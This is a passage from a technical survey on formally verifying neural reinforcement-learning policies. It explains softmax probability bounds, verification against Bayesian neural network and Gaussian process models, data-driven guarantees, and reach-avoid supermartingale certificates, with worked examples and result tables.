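Here M is a constant larger than any value the neurons can take. If t = 0, the constraints force z = y, and if t = 1, they force z = 0, so they reproduce the ReLU function exactly. For each action, the solver runs two optimisations to find the smallest and largest logit over the region.

Softmax isn't linear, so the solver can't optimise the probabilities themselves. But the probability of an action rises with its own logit and falls as the others rise. Its upper limit therefore combines its own highest logit with the lowest logits of the other actions, and its lower limit does the opposite. (In the thesis, the printed formula uses 1 minus the lowest logit for the other actions. This appears to be a slip, because it can give an upper limit that is too low.)

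Suppose that a car can brake or accelerate, and that in some region the logit for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the logit for accelerating between 0 and 1. The probability of braking then lies between e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.5 and e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88. If the logit for braking is always exactly 1 higher than the logit for accelerating, the true probability is about 0.73 throughout the region. The calculated range is wider because it bounds each logit separately and ignores the relationship between them.

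These intervals compound over the horizon. If the probability of an action lies between 0.5 and 0.8 at each step, the probability of taking it twice in a row lies between 0.25 and 0.64, a wider range than for either step alone.

### Choosing where to cut

To keep the intervals narrow, the algorithm divides any region where the limits for some action differ by more than a threshold φ, and it may cut in several directions. The regions are template polyhedra, which are shapes whose flat sides face a fixed set of directions. A box has sides perpendicular to the axes, and an octagon also has diagonal sides. The directions can also follow the policy's decision boundaries, which may greatly reduce the number of regions needed. In a car-following problem, covering one part of the state space took 450 boxes or 334 octagons, but only 25 regions with sides at adjusted angles.

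The algorithm chooses each cut by sampling points in the region and computing the policy's probabilities there. For each direction, it sorts the points along that direction and looks for the place that best separates high probabilities from low ones. It measures this with cross-entropy, which penalises a cut for putting a point with a low probability on the high side or the reverse:

−(1/m) Σ [Yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

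where m is the number of points, pᵢ is the probability of the action at point i, and Yᵢ is 1 on the high side and 0 on the low side.

For example, suppose four points in a row have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A cut in the middle has a cross-entropy of 0.16, while a cut after the first point has 0.51, because it puts the point with probability 0.8 on the low side. The algorithm picks the cut with the lowest cross-entropy over all directions. Sampling can miss extreme values, but the method stays sound because the algorithm accepts a region only after the solver has confirmed its limits.

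### Results for random policies

Bacci tested the method on policies trained with PPO. In the bouncing-ball problem, a paddle has to keep a ball from coming to rest, and in the cruise-control problem, a car has to follow another at a safe distance. Both problems have two actions, and the pendulum problem has three. The table gives the upper bound on the probability of failure from the worst state in the starting region. "Merging" saves work by treating any region wholly inside an earlier one as part of that earlier region.

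| Problem and horizon | Shape of regions | φ | Merging | Failure bound | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Boxes | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Boxes | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0.0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Boxes | 0.5 | No | 0.17 | 64 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Boxes | 0.33 | No | 0.040 | 176 |
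| Cruise control, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Adjusted to the policy | 0.33 | Yes | 0.47 | 70 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Adjusted to the policy | 0.33 | No | 0.038 | 113 |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | Boxes | 0.5 | No | 0.057 | 69 |
| Pendulum, 7 steps | Boxes | 0.5 | No | None | Over 180 |

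The bounds depend heavily on the settings. If the cruise-control tests all used the same policy and starting region, that policy's failure probability is at most 0.031, so most of the 0.47 bound comes from the approximation. With boxes, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.33 reduced the bound from 0.17 to 0.040 but almost tripled the running time.

Merging saves time but can make the bound much looser. With boxes, it raised the bound for the bouncing ball from 0.006 to 0.63. Bacci attributes this to a few large regions absorbing many smaller ones. If a large region can reach an unsafe state, everything it has absorbed gets the same high failure bound. The refinement step doesn't divide these large regions because it depends only on how much the action probabilities vary within a region, and here they vary little.

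Checking that every new region lies inside earlier ones can prove a deterministic policy safe over an infinite horizon. Bacci uses this check in a separate method for policies with noisy sensors. The check rarely works for random policies because softmax gives every action a positive probability, so even very unlikely actions lead to new regions.

The pendulum, which has nonlinear dynamics and a third action, was the hardest problem. Its analysis exceeded the three-hour limit at seven steps. With octagons, which gave the best bounds in the other problems, it exceeded the limit at six. Solving the optimisation problems is also far slower than MOSAIC's bound propagation.

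### What breaks with continuous actions or Gaussian noise

Both methods rely on a finite list of actions. Under the original policy, u = −0.5x, the actions in the box from 0.3 to 0.5 take every value from −0.25 to −0.15. Halving the box halves this range but still leaves infinitely many actions. The policy chooses a single action only at a single point, so MOSAIC's splitting step would never finish. Probability limits don't help with a random policy over a continuous range of actions either, because each exact action usually has probability zero.

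We could instead enclose all the actions in one interval, but treating the state and action separately makes the next box too wide, as it does in reachable-set calculations. These errors build up over time, which is called the wrapping effect. Bacci writes that continuous actions magnify this effect and leaves such actions to future work.

Gaussian noise causes a different problem, because it has infinitely many possible outcomes. MOSAIC requires a finite list of outcomes with their probabilities, for instance that a box moves to one place with probability 0.8 and to another with probability 0.2.

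One solution is to divide the noise into finitely many ranges and treat each as a fault. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) uses such a partition to build interval Markov chains for nonlinear systems, including those with non-Gaussian noise. In the running example, four groups of outcomes describe one step from the box between 0.3 and 0.5 under the original policy, with noise of standard deviation 0.2.

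| Noise | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to −0.2 | 0.157 | −0.45 to 0.05 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.683 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.157 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Below −0.6 or above 0.6 | 0.003 | Possibly unsafe |

Only the last row can lead to the unsafe set, so the probability of failure in this step is at most 0.0027. The true probability from x = 0.5, the worst state in the box, is about 0.00009. Moving the outer cuts to ±0.7 reduces the bound to about 0.0005.

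This restores finite branching, but the number of boxes grows faster. MOSAIC would count the last row as failure and explore it no further. The other three outcomes can turn one starting box into 3⁷ = 2,187 boxes after seven steps, compared with 128 for two outcomes. The boxes also become wider, from 0.2 for the original to 0.5 for the one in the second row. A fixed set of regions, as in an interval Markov chain, prevents the number from growing with the horizon but brings back the exponential growth with dimension.

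### Later work

More recent methods improve on Bacci and Parker's bounds and horizons. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the continuous state space into finitely many units before training and give the network the unit as its input instead of the exact state. The action probabilities are then constant within each unit, so the verifier can find them by running the network once per unit, without any optimisation.

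The finite model also reuses regions based on these units, which slows its growth. Yang and colleagues report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the previous best method. But a policy trained in the usual way doesn't have this structure, so an engineer would have to train a new one.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by which conditions they meet, such as whether x is above 0.3. If the resulting model appears unsafe, the algorithm checks whether the failure could happen in the real system, and adds conditions if it couldn't. This is harder when outcomes are random, because a single path to failure may be too unlikely to exceed the allowed probability of failure. The evidence against a policy may therefore consist of many paths whose probabilities add up.

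The algorithm decides whether a policy's failure probability is below a given limit. Vinzent and colleagues run it repeatedly with different limits to obtain both lower and upper bounds on that probability, whereas MOSAIC gave only upper bounds. In their experiments, translating the same problems for existing probabilistic model checkers was ineffective. Neither of these later methods appears to extend the approach to continuous actions or to noise with a density.

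## Learned dynamics: bounds for Bayesian neural network models

In reinforcement learning, the environment is often known only through records of which state followed each state and action. Wicker and colleagues fit a Bayesian neural network (BNN) to these records and verify the policy against the network.

### From data to a transition kernel

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) fitted to the records indicates how well the data support its predictions, whereas an ordinary network would only predict one next state for each state and action. Training starts with a prior distribution over the BNN's weights, chosen before seeing the data, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior distribution, which favours weights that fit the data. Networks drawn from the posterior mostly agree where data are plentiful and tend to disagree where data are scarce.

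To simulate one step, we draw weights w from the posterior, compute the network's output f_w(x, u), and add Gaussian noise. The transition kernel averages over all possible weights:

T(A | x, u) = ∫ P(f_w(x, u) + noise lies in A) p(w | data) dw.

The exact posterior is intractable, so Wicker and colleagues approximate it in two ways. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces a list of sampled weight settings, and variational inference (VI) fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights. The 2021 experiments use VI, and most of those in the journal version use HMC.

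In each episode, the program runs the current policy in the environment, adds the new records to the data, and updates both the BNN and the policy. Training on one of the obstacle courses described below took 15 episodes of 20 runs each, with at most 25 steps per run. The total is at most 7,500 steps, which is small for reinforcement learning.

### The backward recursion over cells and weights

The algorithm divides the state space into cells and works backwards from the target. Write Lₖ(q) for its lower bound on the reach-avoid probability from any state in cell q with k steps left. With no steps left, L₀(q) is 1 for cells inside the target and 0 for all others. For each further step, the algorithm processes every cell outside the target and the unsafe set as follows:

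1. It uses bound propagation to find a box that contains every action the policy might choose in the cell.
2. It draws weights from the posterior and adds a margin on either side of each, which gives a box of weights.
3. It propagates the cell, the actions and the weights through the BNN, and widens the result by ε in each direction to allow for noise. The noise stays within ±ε with probability 0.99 in each dimension.
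4. It looks up the bounds already computed for all the cells that the resulting box touches. If the lowest of them is at least a threshold v, it keeps the box of weights.
5. After a set number of draws, it computes the posterior probability of the weights it has kept, counting any overlaps once. It multiplies this by v and by 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables.

With several thresholds v₁ < v₂ < …, the recursion is

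Lₖ₊₁(q) = 0.99ⁿ × Σ vᵢ P(Hᵢ | data), added up over all i,

where Hᵢ is the set of weights for which the lowest bound among the reachable cells lies between vᵢ and vᵢ₊₁.

The soundness theorem states that Lₖ(q) ≤ Vₖ(x) for every state x in q, provided that the sets Hᵢ do not overlap. The proof is by induction. With no steps left, the inequality holds by definition. Suppose that it holds with k steps left. Vₖ₊₁(x) is the average of Vₖ over all weights and all noise. Leaving out the noise beyond ±ε and the weights that the algorithm did not keep can only lower this average, because probabilities are never negative. Replacing Vₖ with the lowest bound in the reachable cells can only lower it further. The result is at least Lₖ₊₁(q). The bound therefore still holds when too few weights are drawn, but it is looser.

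A variant of the running example shows the calculation with a single weight. Suppose the strength of the action's effect is unknown, so the next state is x + θu + noise, where θ is learned from data and has a Gaussian posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The policy is still u = −0.5x and the target is still |x| ≤ 0.3, but the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so ε is 0.0515.

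In the cell from 0.40 to 0.42, the actions lie between −0.21 and −0.20. If θ is between 0.9 and 1.1, the next state is at most 0.42 − 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.0515 = 0.2915, which is inside the target, so the algorithm keeps this box of weights. If θ is between 0.8 and 0.9, the next state could be as high as 0.3115, which is outside the target, so the algorithm discards the box. With enough small boxes, it keeps nearly all values of θ above 0.858, which have a posterior probability of 0.923. The bound with one step left is then 0.99 × 0.923 ≈ 0.914. The true probability from x = 0.42, the worst state in the cell, is about 0.999.

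The choice of threshold matters from the next step on. From the cell between 0.60 and 0.62, most weights lead to cells just outside the target. Cells up to 0.40 have a bound of at least 0.969, and cells up to 0.42 have a bound of at least 0.914.

| Threshold | Posterior probability of the weights kept | Bound with two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.969 | 0.829 | 0.795 |
| 0.914 | 0.947 | 0.856 |
| Both | 0.829 and a further 0.118 | 0.902 |

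The stricter threshold gives a worse bound because it discards weights that are nearly as good. The published algorithm uses one threshold per cell, equal to the best bound among nearby cells. Any choice of threshold is sound, and Wicker and colleagues report that this one works well in practice.

A real network has many more weights, which makes step 5 harder. The 2021 model of a sliding puck has six inputs, 64 hidden neurons and four outputs, which gives 708 weights and biases. If they are independent, a box that covers the central 99% of each one has a probability of 0.99⁷⁰⁸, or less than 0.001. To contain 96% of the posterior, a single box would have to extend four standard deviations either side of the mean for every weight, and such a wide box loosens the propagated bounds. In the 2021 tests, more draws and a wider margin improved the bound, but Wicker and colleagues warn that too wide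 a margin makes it worse. With HMC the posterior is a finite list of weight settings, so the algorithm can check each one separately.

### Choosing actions that are easier to verify

For synthesis, the recursion takes the largest bound over all actions in each cell. (The printed formula multiplies by the upper end of each band of thresholds, which would not give a lower bound. This appears to be a slip for the lower end.) In practice, Wicker and colleagues divide the range of actions into parts and try the midpoint of each. For each candidate, they draw 250 weight settings, find the lowest bound among the cells reachable under each setting, and average these bounds. They record the action with the highest average in a table. The average is only an estimate, so the guarantee must come from running the verification recursion on the finished table.

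A table becomes impractical when there are many action dimensions. The alternative is to train a separate policy network for each time step, starting with the last. The training objective favours actions that lead towards states with high bounds and away from states with low ones, and it uses the worst case within a small distance of each training state. Verification can still give a sound bound for the resulting policies, although they are not optimal. The 2021 version also trains a neural policy, using gradient descent on the bound itself.

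### The experiments

The main experiments in the journal version use a puck that slides across a plane. Its state has two position variables and two velocity variables, and its two continuous actions are forces. At each step the puck keeps 93% of its velocity, and the policy can add at most 0.07 to it in each direction. These dynamics are linear, but a BNN with one hidden layer of 50 neurons has to learn them from data.

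There are three obstacle courses. In v1, one obstacle stands between the start and the target. v2 adds two more that block off one side, and in Zigzag the puck has to weave between five triangles. The cells are 0.02 wide in position and 0.08 in velocity. Synthesis tries 100 actions in each cell. On 90 processor cores, training the model and the first policy took about ten minutes, verification over 50 steps about six hours, and synthesis about eight hours.

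| Course | Policy | Simulated success rate | Average lower bound | Share of states with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| v1 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| v2 | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| v2 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Zigzag | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

Synthesis raised the average bound by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. (The paper's introduction gives a factor of eight to nine, which the table does not support.) The success rate also improved. Wicker and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary training only penalises getting close to an obstacle, whereas synthesis aims directly at the reach-avoid requirement.

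Each learned policy in this table is a lookup table with one action per cell. The 2021 paper gives better evidence for neural policies, because each of its policies is a network with one hidden layer of 32 or 64 neurons. These results cover only starting states near the target.

| Vehicle | Simulated success, learned policy | Average bound, learned policy | Simulated success, synthesised | Average bound, synthesised |
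|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, no obstacles | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Simple car, Zigzag | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, no obstacles | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

Deeper models are harder to verify, but much of the apparent effect of depth came from drawing too few weights from the posterior. The average bound over half of the v1 course was 0.811 with one hidden layer of 12 neurons, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Drawing more weights raised the bound for the three-layer model to 0.867, and verification took only 1.5 times as long.

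The introduction to the 2021 paper mentions certifying a 25-dimensional car agent. The car runs in a physics simulator and has 23 state variables and two actions. The guarantee covers a single step and bounds the probability that the next action does not move the car away from the target. Wicker and colleagues explain that a reach-avoid bound would have needed too many cells. The largest system for which they report a bound on reaching the target is a ball-shaped robot with eight state variables, and they divided only the variables that mattered for safety into cells. The journal version tests the puck in up to 48 dimensions, again for one step, and obtains a bound of about 0.5.

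### How the noise factor compounds

Because of the factor 0.99ⁿ, the bound for a cell at least d steps from the target is at most 0.99ⁿᵈ. This limit depends on the distance from the target and not on the horizon, so a long horizon does not lower it for states close to the target. The table shows the highest possible bound, even if the BNN is perfectly certain and the propagation is exact.

| Steps from the target | 3 variables | 4 variables | 8 variables | 4 variables, with 0.999 instead of 0.99 |
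|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.860 | 0.818 | 0.669 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.740 | 0.669 | 0.448 | 0.961 |
| 20 | 0.547 | 0.448 | 0.200 | 0.923 |
| 50 | 0.221 | 0.134 | 0.018 | 0.819 |

A puck that needed all 50 steps could therefore never have a bound above 0.134. In Zigzag, the synthesised policy has an average bound of 0.710 over all states. Only 91% of states have a positive bound, so the average over those states is 0.78. If they were all equally far from the target, they could be at most six steps away. The 50-step horizon is therefore a poor guide to the length of the verified runs.

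For the learned policy in Zigzag, the same division gives 0.189/0.193, or about 0.98, which is above the limit of 0.961 for any state outside the target. If the program applied the factor as described, a large share of the states with a positive bound must already have been in the target, and the policy had hardly any guarantee elsewhere. The synthesised hovercraft policy's average of 0.971 is also above the one-step limit, probably for the same reason.

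The loss depends partly on how much of the noise is kept. Keeping 99.9% in each dimension instead of 99% widens the allowance for noise by 28% but raises the limit at ten steps from 0.669 to 0.961. This helps if the cells and the target are large compared with the noise. If the noise is large, the method gives no useful bound. With the running example's original standard deviation of 0.2, the central 99% of the noise spans 1.03, while the target is only 0.6 wide. The target is too narrow to contain the next state for all of that noise, so every cell outside it has a bound of zero, although the true probability of reaching it in one step from x = 0.4 is 0.685. An interval MDP avoids this by computing the probability of landing in each cell instead of requiring all the likely noise to lead to good cells.

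Other methods have factors of the same form. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses samples of the disturbance to show that a single step makes enough progress with probability at least 1 − ε. Over K steps, this lower bound becomes (1 − ε)ᴷ, so it is higher for states closer to the target, which need fewer steps.

### A guarantee about the model

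The theorem bounds the reach-avoid probability of the BNN, not of the environment. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed posterior may give safety probabilities that do not match the true ones. Their 2021 comparison with simulation uses runs of the BNN itself, so it tests only how loose the bound is and can't reveal such a mismatch.

A posterior that understates the uncertainty raises the bound. In the one-weight example, halving the standard deviation of θ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the bound for the cell [0.40, 0.42] from 0.914 to 0.988, although the system is unchanged. If the true value of θ were 0.6, because the motor is weaker than the data suggested, the probability of reaching the target in one step from x = 0.42 would be only 0.618, so both bounds would be too high, especially the second.

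A real experiment comparing HMC with VI shows the same effect. On the v1 course, the VI model's uncertainty was five to ten times lower than the HMC model's. The average bound for the learned policy was 0.399 with VI and 0.212 with HMC, although the simulated success rates were close, at 0.832 and 0.789. Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound to VI's known tendency to underestimate uncertainty. After synthesis, the bounds were nearly equal, at 0.762 for VI and 0.789 for HMC. A higher bound is therefore evidence of a safer policy only if both bounds use the same posterior.

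A separate problem is that the model redraws the weights at every step. Suppose the posterior assigns probability 0.9 to weights under which an action takes the system into the target, and 0.1 to weights under which it has no effect. In the environment, only one of these is true, and repeating an action that has no effect won't help, so the probability of success is 0.9 however many steps are available. The BNN model makes a new draw at each step, so its probability of success within three steps is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. A sound lower bound for the model could therefore be far too high for the environment, even if the posterior is exactly right.

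For staying safe, the error is in the opposite direction. If a manoeuvre is harmless with probability 0.9 and the system repeats it ten times, redrawing the weights gives 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while the correct figure is 0.9. A reach-avoid requirement combines both kinds of event, so it isn't clear in advance whether the bound will be too high or too low.

Wicker and colleagues note that redrawing the weights at each step is common in the literature. It also makes the recursion possible, because with fixed weights, the earlier part of a run would give information about the weights, and the future would no longer depend on the present state alone. Redrawing is appropriate if the spread of the weights represents conditions that change at every step, but not if it represents uncertainty about a fixed quantity, such as a motor's strength.

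### Gaussian processes and error bounds

A Gaussian process also represents uncertainty, by giving each input a predicted mean and a standard deviation that is small near the data and large far from them. Unlike BNNs, Gaussian processes have theorems that bound the distance between the prediction and the true function. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) uses such a theorem to verify the real system instead of the model.

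They assume that the unknown dynamics f are not too irregular, as measured by a mathematical norm with a known limit B. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ β s(x) for every x at once,

where μ(x) is the predicted mean and s(x) the predicted standard deviation. The factor β grows with B and with the size of the measurement errors, and it also grows as δ shrinks.

The method builds an interval MDP, which has lower and upper limits on the probability of moving from one cell to another. To find the lower limit, it shrinks the destination cell by a margin ε on every side. If the predicted mean lands inside the shrunken cell from every state in the starting cell, the true next state lands in the full cell with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. Otherwise the lower limit is zero. The algorithm then computes the lowest and highest probability of staying safe over all possible sequences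 of actions, so its result holds for every policy that uses those actions.

The factor (1 − δ)ⁿ applies at every step, as the noise factor does for the BNN. This is more cautious than necessary here. The theorem covers all states at once, so if the error limit holds at the first step, it holds at every later step too. Treating the model's error as a new draw at each step can only lower this bound.

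Jackson and colleagues tested the method on systems with two state variables, using 1,000 data points and 1,024 square cells. For a system that switches between two linear rules, some starting cells remained safe over 1,000 steps regardless of the choice of action. But for a nonlinear system that slowly spirals outwards, only starting states around the centre still had a guarantee after six steps. In one test, reducing the margin ε made the lower bound zero almost everywhere, because the error limit no longer held with a useful probability.

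The method also differs from the BNN approach in having deterministic dynamics and a policy with a finite list of actions. Its probabilities therefore come only from ignorance of f, and it does not cover the combination in the 2021 claim. The known limit B is a strong assumption because engineers usually can't check it from the data.

Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) derives error bounds for systems with bounded random disturbances. *NNSynth* (2021) allows continuous actions and combines a known formula with a Gaussian process that models the formula's error. But it uses the resulting distribution as the transition kernel, so its guarantee depends on the learned model, as with a BNN.

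Gaussian processes also become slow with large datasets and many dimensions, which was the main argument for BNNs. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, address this by combining neural networks with Gaussian processes. They convert the combined model into an interval MDP, and their largest test is a nonlinear random system with five state variables. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022), which extends the work of Jackson and colleagues, points out that the same interval construction would suit other learned models if they had sound error limits, but BNNs lack such limits.

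### Bounding the error with fresh data

Recent methods obtain guarantees about the real system by sampling it directly. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) considers systems whose next state is f(x, u) plus noise, where both f and the noise distribution may be unknown. The method requires a Lipschitz constant for f and the ability to sample f and the noise separately.

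In the running example, one sample shows that the action −0.2 takes x = 0.4 to 0.2, apart from noise. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, the same action takes every state between 0.35 and 0.45 to somewhere between 0.15 and 0.25. With enough samples, such ranges of starting states cover a whole cell, which proves that from every state in it, some action leads to a chosen region. Nazeri and colleagues then count how often samples of the noise would carry the system from that region into each cell, and compute confidence limits for the true probabilities. This gives an interval MDP whose lower bound applies to the real system with a confidence the user chooses.

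The policy may use any action in a continuous range, and the dynamics may be nonlinear and random. However, sampling f without its noise may require a simulator, and the method constructs its own policy instead of verifying a trained network. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to fully unknown systems, over finite and infinite horizons, but requires a lot of data. *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2025), which uses a different statistical technique, obtains tight reach-avoid bounds for a temperature-control problem from 7,000 samples per action.

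Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, study a setting closer to that of Wicker and colleagues. They train a neural policy and a neural model of the dynamics, then measure the model's errors on held-out data. If there are 999 such errors, conformal prediction guarantees that a new error drawn in the same way is no larger than the 990th smallest with probability at least 0.99. This guarantee requires no assumption about the model's accuracy or about the environment, which may be random. A less accurate model has larger errors, so the bound is larger.

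Ma and colleagues add the margin to the model's predictions and compute reachable sets. If these sets avoid the unsafe states, the policy is safe with at least the stated probability over a finite horizon. They tested the method in seven settings, including cartpole, lane following and drone control, and report high rewards and stronger provable guarantees than the other methods they compared.

| Work | Dynamics | Actions | Object of the guarantee | Main condition |
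|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues | Random, learned as a BNN | Continuous | The BNN, from every state in a cell | The posterior describes the environment |
| Jackson and colleagues | Deterministic, unknown | Finite list | The real system, from every state in a cell | A known limit on how irregular f is |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Random, unknown | Continuous | The real system, with a chosen confidence | A known Lipschitz constant and separate samples of f and the noise |
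| Ma and colleagues | Random, unknown | Chosen by a neural policy | The real system, averaged over starting states | Test data drawn in the same way as future runs |

The average over starting states in the last row is a weakness because it can hide unsafe states. If 1% of starting states always lead to a crash and the rest are safe, the policy is still safe with probability 0.99 on average. The BNN bound is computed separately for each cell, so it would expose the unsafe region, provided the model had learned the danger there.

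## Certificates that decrease on average: reach-avoid supermartingales

Interval models and the Bayesian neural network method both compute a bound for every cell at every step. A certificate replaces that recursion with a single function of the state, and it can prove a bound on the reach-avoid probability over an infinite horizon.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for exactly this problem, the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). For a required probability ρ below 1, a RASM is a continuous function V that gives every state a number of at least 0 and meets three conditions:

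1. V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state x.
2. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) for every unsafe state x.
3. For some fixed ε > 0, the average of V at the next state is at most V(x) − ε, for every x outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − ρ).

In the running example, take V(x) = x²/0.16. V is at most 1 on the starting set, |x| ≤ 0.4, and at least 1/0.16 = 6.25 on the unsafe set, |x| ≥ 1.

The next state is 0.5x + w, and w has variance 0.04. The square of the next state therefore averages 0.25x² + 0.04, and V at the next state averages 0.25V(x) + 0.25, so V falls on average by 0.75V(x) − 0.25. Outside the target, |x| is above 0.3 and V(x) is above 0.5625, so V falls by more than 0.17 on average. All three conditions hold with 1/(1 − ρ) = 6.25, which proves that the reach-avoid probability is at least 0.84 from every starting state.

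### From an average decrease to a probability

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that the conditions are sufficient. In the proof, each trajectory stops as soon as it enters the target or reaches a state where V is at least 1/(1 − ρ).

Every trajectory stops with probability 1. V starts at 1 or less, falls by at least ε per step on average, and never goes below 0, so the average number of steps before stopping is at most 1/ε. In the running example, this bound is less than six steps.

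Since V never rises on average before stopping, its average value at the stopping time is at most 1. If a fraction q of trajectories stop at a value of 1/(1 − ρ) or more, they contribute at least q/(1 − ρ) to that average, so q is at most 1 − ρ. In the running example, 6.25q ≤ 1, so q ≤ 0.16. The other trajectories stop in the target without having visited the unsafe set, because V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) everywhere in that set.

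The argument doesn't require integrating over whole trajectories or limiting their length. But the bound it gives can be very loose. Numerical integration puts the true failure probability from x = 0.4 at about 0.00008, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the bound of 0.16. A later example shows that a different V can give a much tighter bound.

When there is an unsafe set, ρ has to be below 1, because V would have to be infinite on that set if ρ were 1.

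### Older certificates for parts of the problem

Engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that deterministic systems settle down. A Lyapunov function decreases at every step of every trajectory, so a trajectory that starts where the function is low can never reach a state where it is high. This is seldom possible in random systems, because a disturbance can increase the function's value. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) compares three certificates that require a condition to hold only on average.

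| Certificate | Value on unsafe states | Average change per step | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking supermartingale | No condition | Falls by at least ε outside the target | The system reaches the target with probability 1 |
| Stochastic barrier function | At least 1/(1 − ρ) | Does not rise | The system avoids the unsafe set forever with probability at least ρ |
| RASM | At least 1/(1 − ρ) | Falls by at least ε outside the target | The system reaches the target safely with probability at least ρ |

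Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced stochastic barrier functions in papers from 2004 and 2007. The RASM's threshold of 1/(1 − ρ) comes from these functions. Ranking supermartingales come from computer science, where researchers use them to prove that a program with random steps will eventually finish.

At every step in the running example, the noise has a small chance, never below about one in two million, of throwing the system into the unsafe set. Over an infinite horizon, the system would eventually enter the unsafe set with probability 1, so no stochastic barrier function exists for any ρ above 0. A RASM does exist, because a trajectory has succeeded once it enters the target, and later disturbances don't change that.

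Earlier methods for finding barrier functions mostly searched among polynomials using convex optimisation. Žikelić and colleagues point out that this restricts both the dynamics and the policy to polynomials, which excludes ordinary neural policies.

### Whether a suitable certificate exists

A method based on sufficient conditions could reject good policies because no certificate exists for them. In principle, this is hardly a problem for RASMs.

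If F(x) is the probability of failure from state x, the reach-avoid probability is 1 − F(x). When the policy meets the requirement, the function F(x)/(1 − ρ) is at most 1 on the starting states and equals 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe states. Its average doesn't change from one step to the next, because F(x) is the average of F over the possible next states. A RASM must decrease by ε on average at each step. Adding a small multiple of the expected number of steps left produces this decrease, since that number drops by one per step on average.

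The construction works if the reach-avoid probability exceeds ρ by some margin and the expected number of steps is bounded. The function may jump at the edge of the target or the unsafe set, but with Gaussian noise a steep ramp can replace the jump and reduce the margin only slightly. In the running example, a RASM therefore exists even for ρ = 0.9999.

This does not help anyone find it, because computing F is the original problem. The ramp may also be so steep that it is hard for a neural network to learn or a verifier to check.

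### Learning the certificate

Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and V as neural networks and search for them with two programs, a learner and a verifier. They train the initial policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set.

The learner then adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce a loss, which is positive wherever a sampled state breaks one of the conditions. For the third condition, it estimates the average of V at the next state from random draws of the noise. The loss also penalises large Lipschitz constants, which would make checking slower. A final layer that outputs only positive numbers keeps V above 0.

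This training doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof comes entirely from the verifier. Bound propagation over small cells is enough to check the conditions on the starting and unsafe states. The average decrease is harder to check, because the average of a neural network's output over random noise generally has no known formula.

To bound the average, the verifier divides the noise into ranges, finds an upper limit for V over each range, and adds up these limits, weighted by the probabilities of the ranges. In the running example, V is 1 at x = 0.4, and its true average at the next state is 0.5. If we cut the noise at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and cap V at 6.25 beyond the edge of the unsafe set, the upper limit on the average is 1.49, which is too high to rule out an increase. Cutting the noise every 0.1 between −0.6 and 0.6 lowers the limit to 0.68, which proves that V decreases on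 average from this state.

To cover all states, the verifier checks a slightly stricter condition at the points of a grid. If every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, it is enough that at each relevant point

average of V at the next state < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

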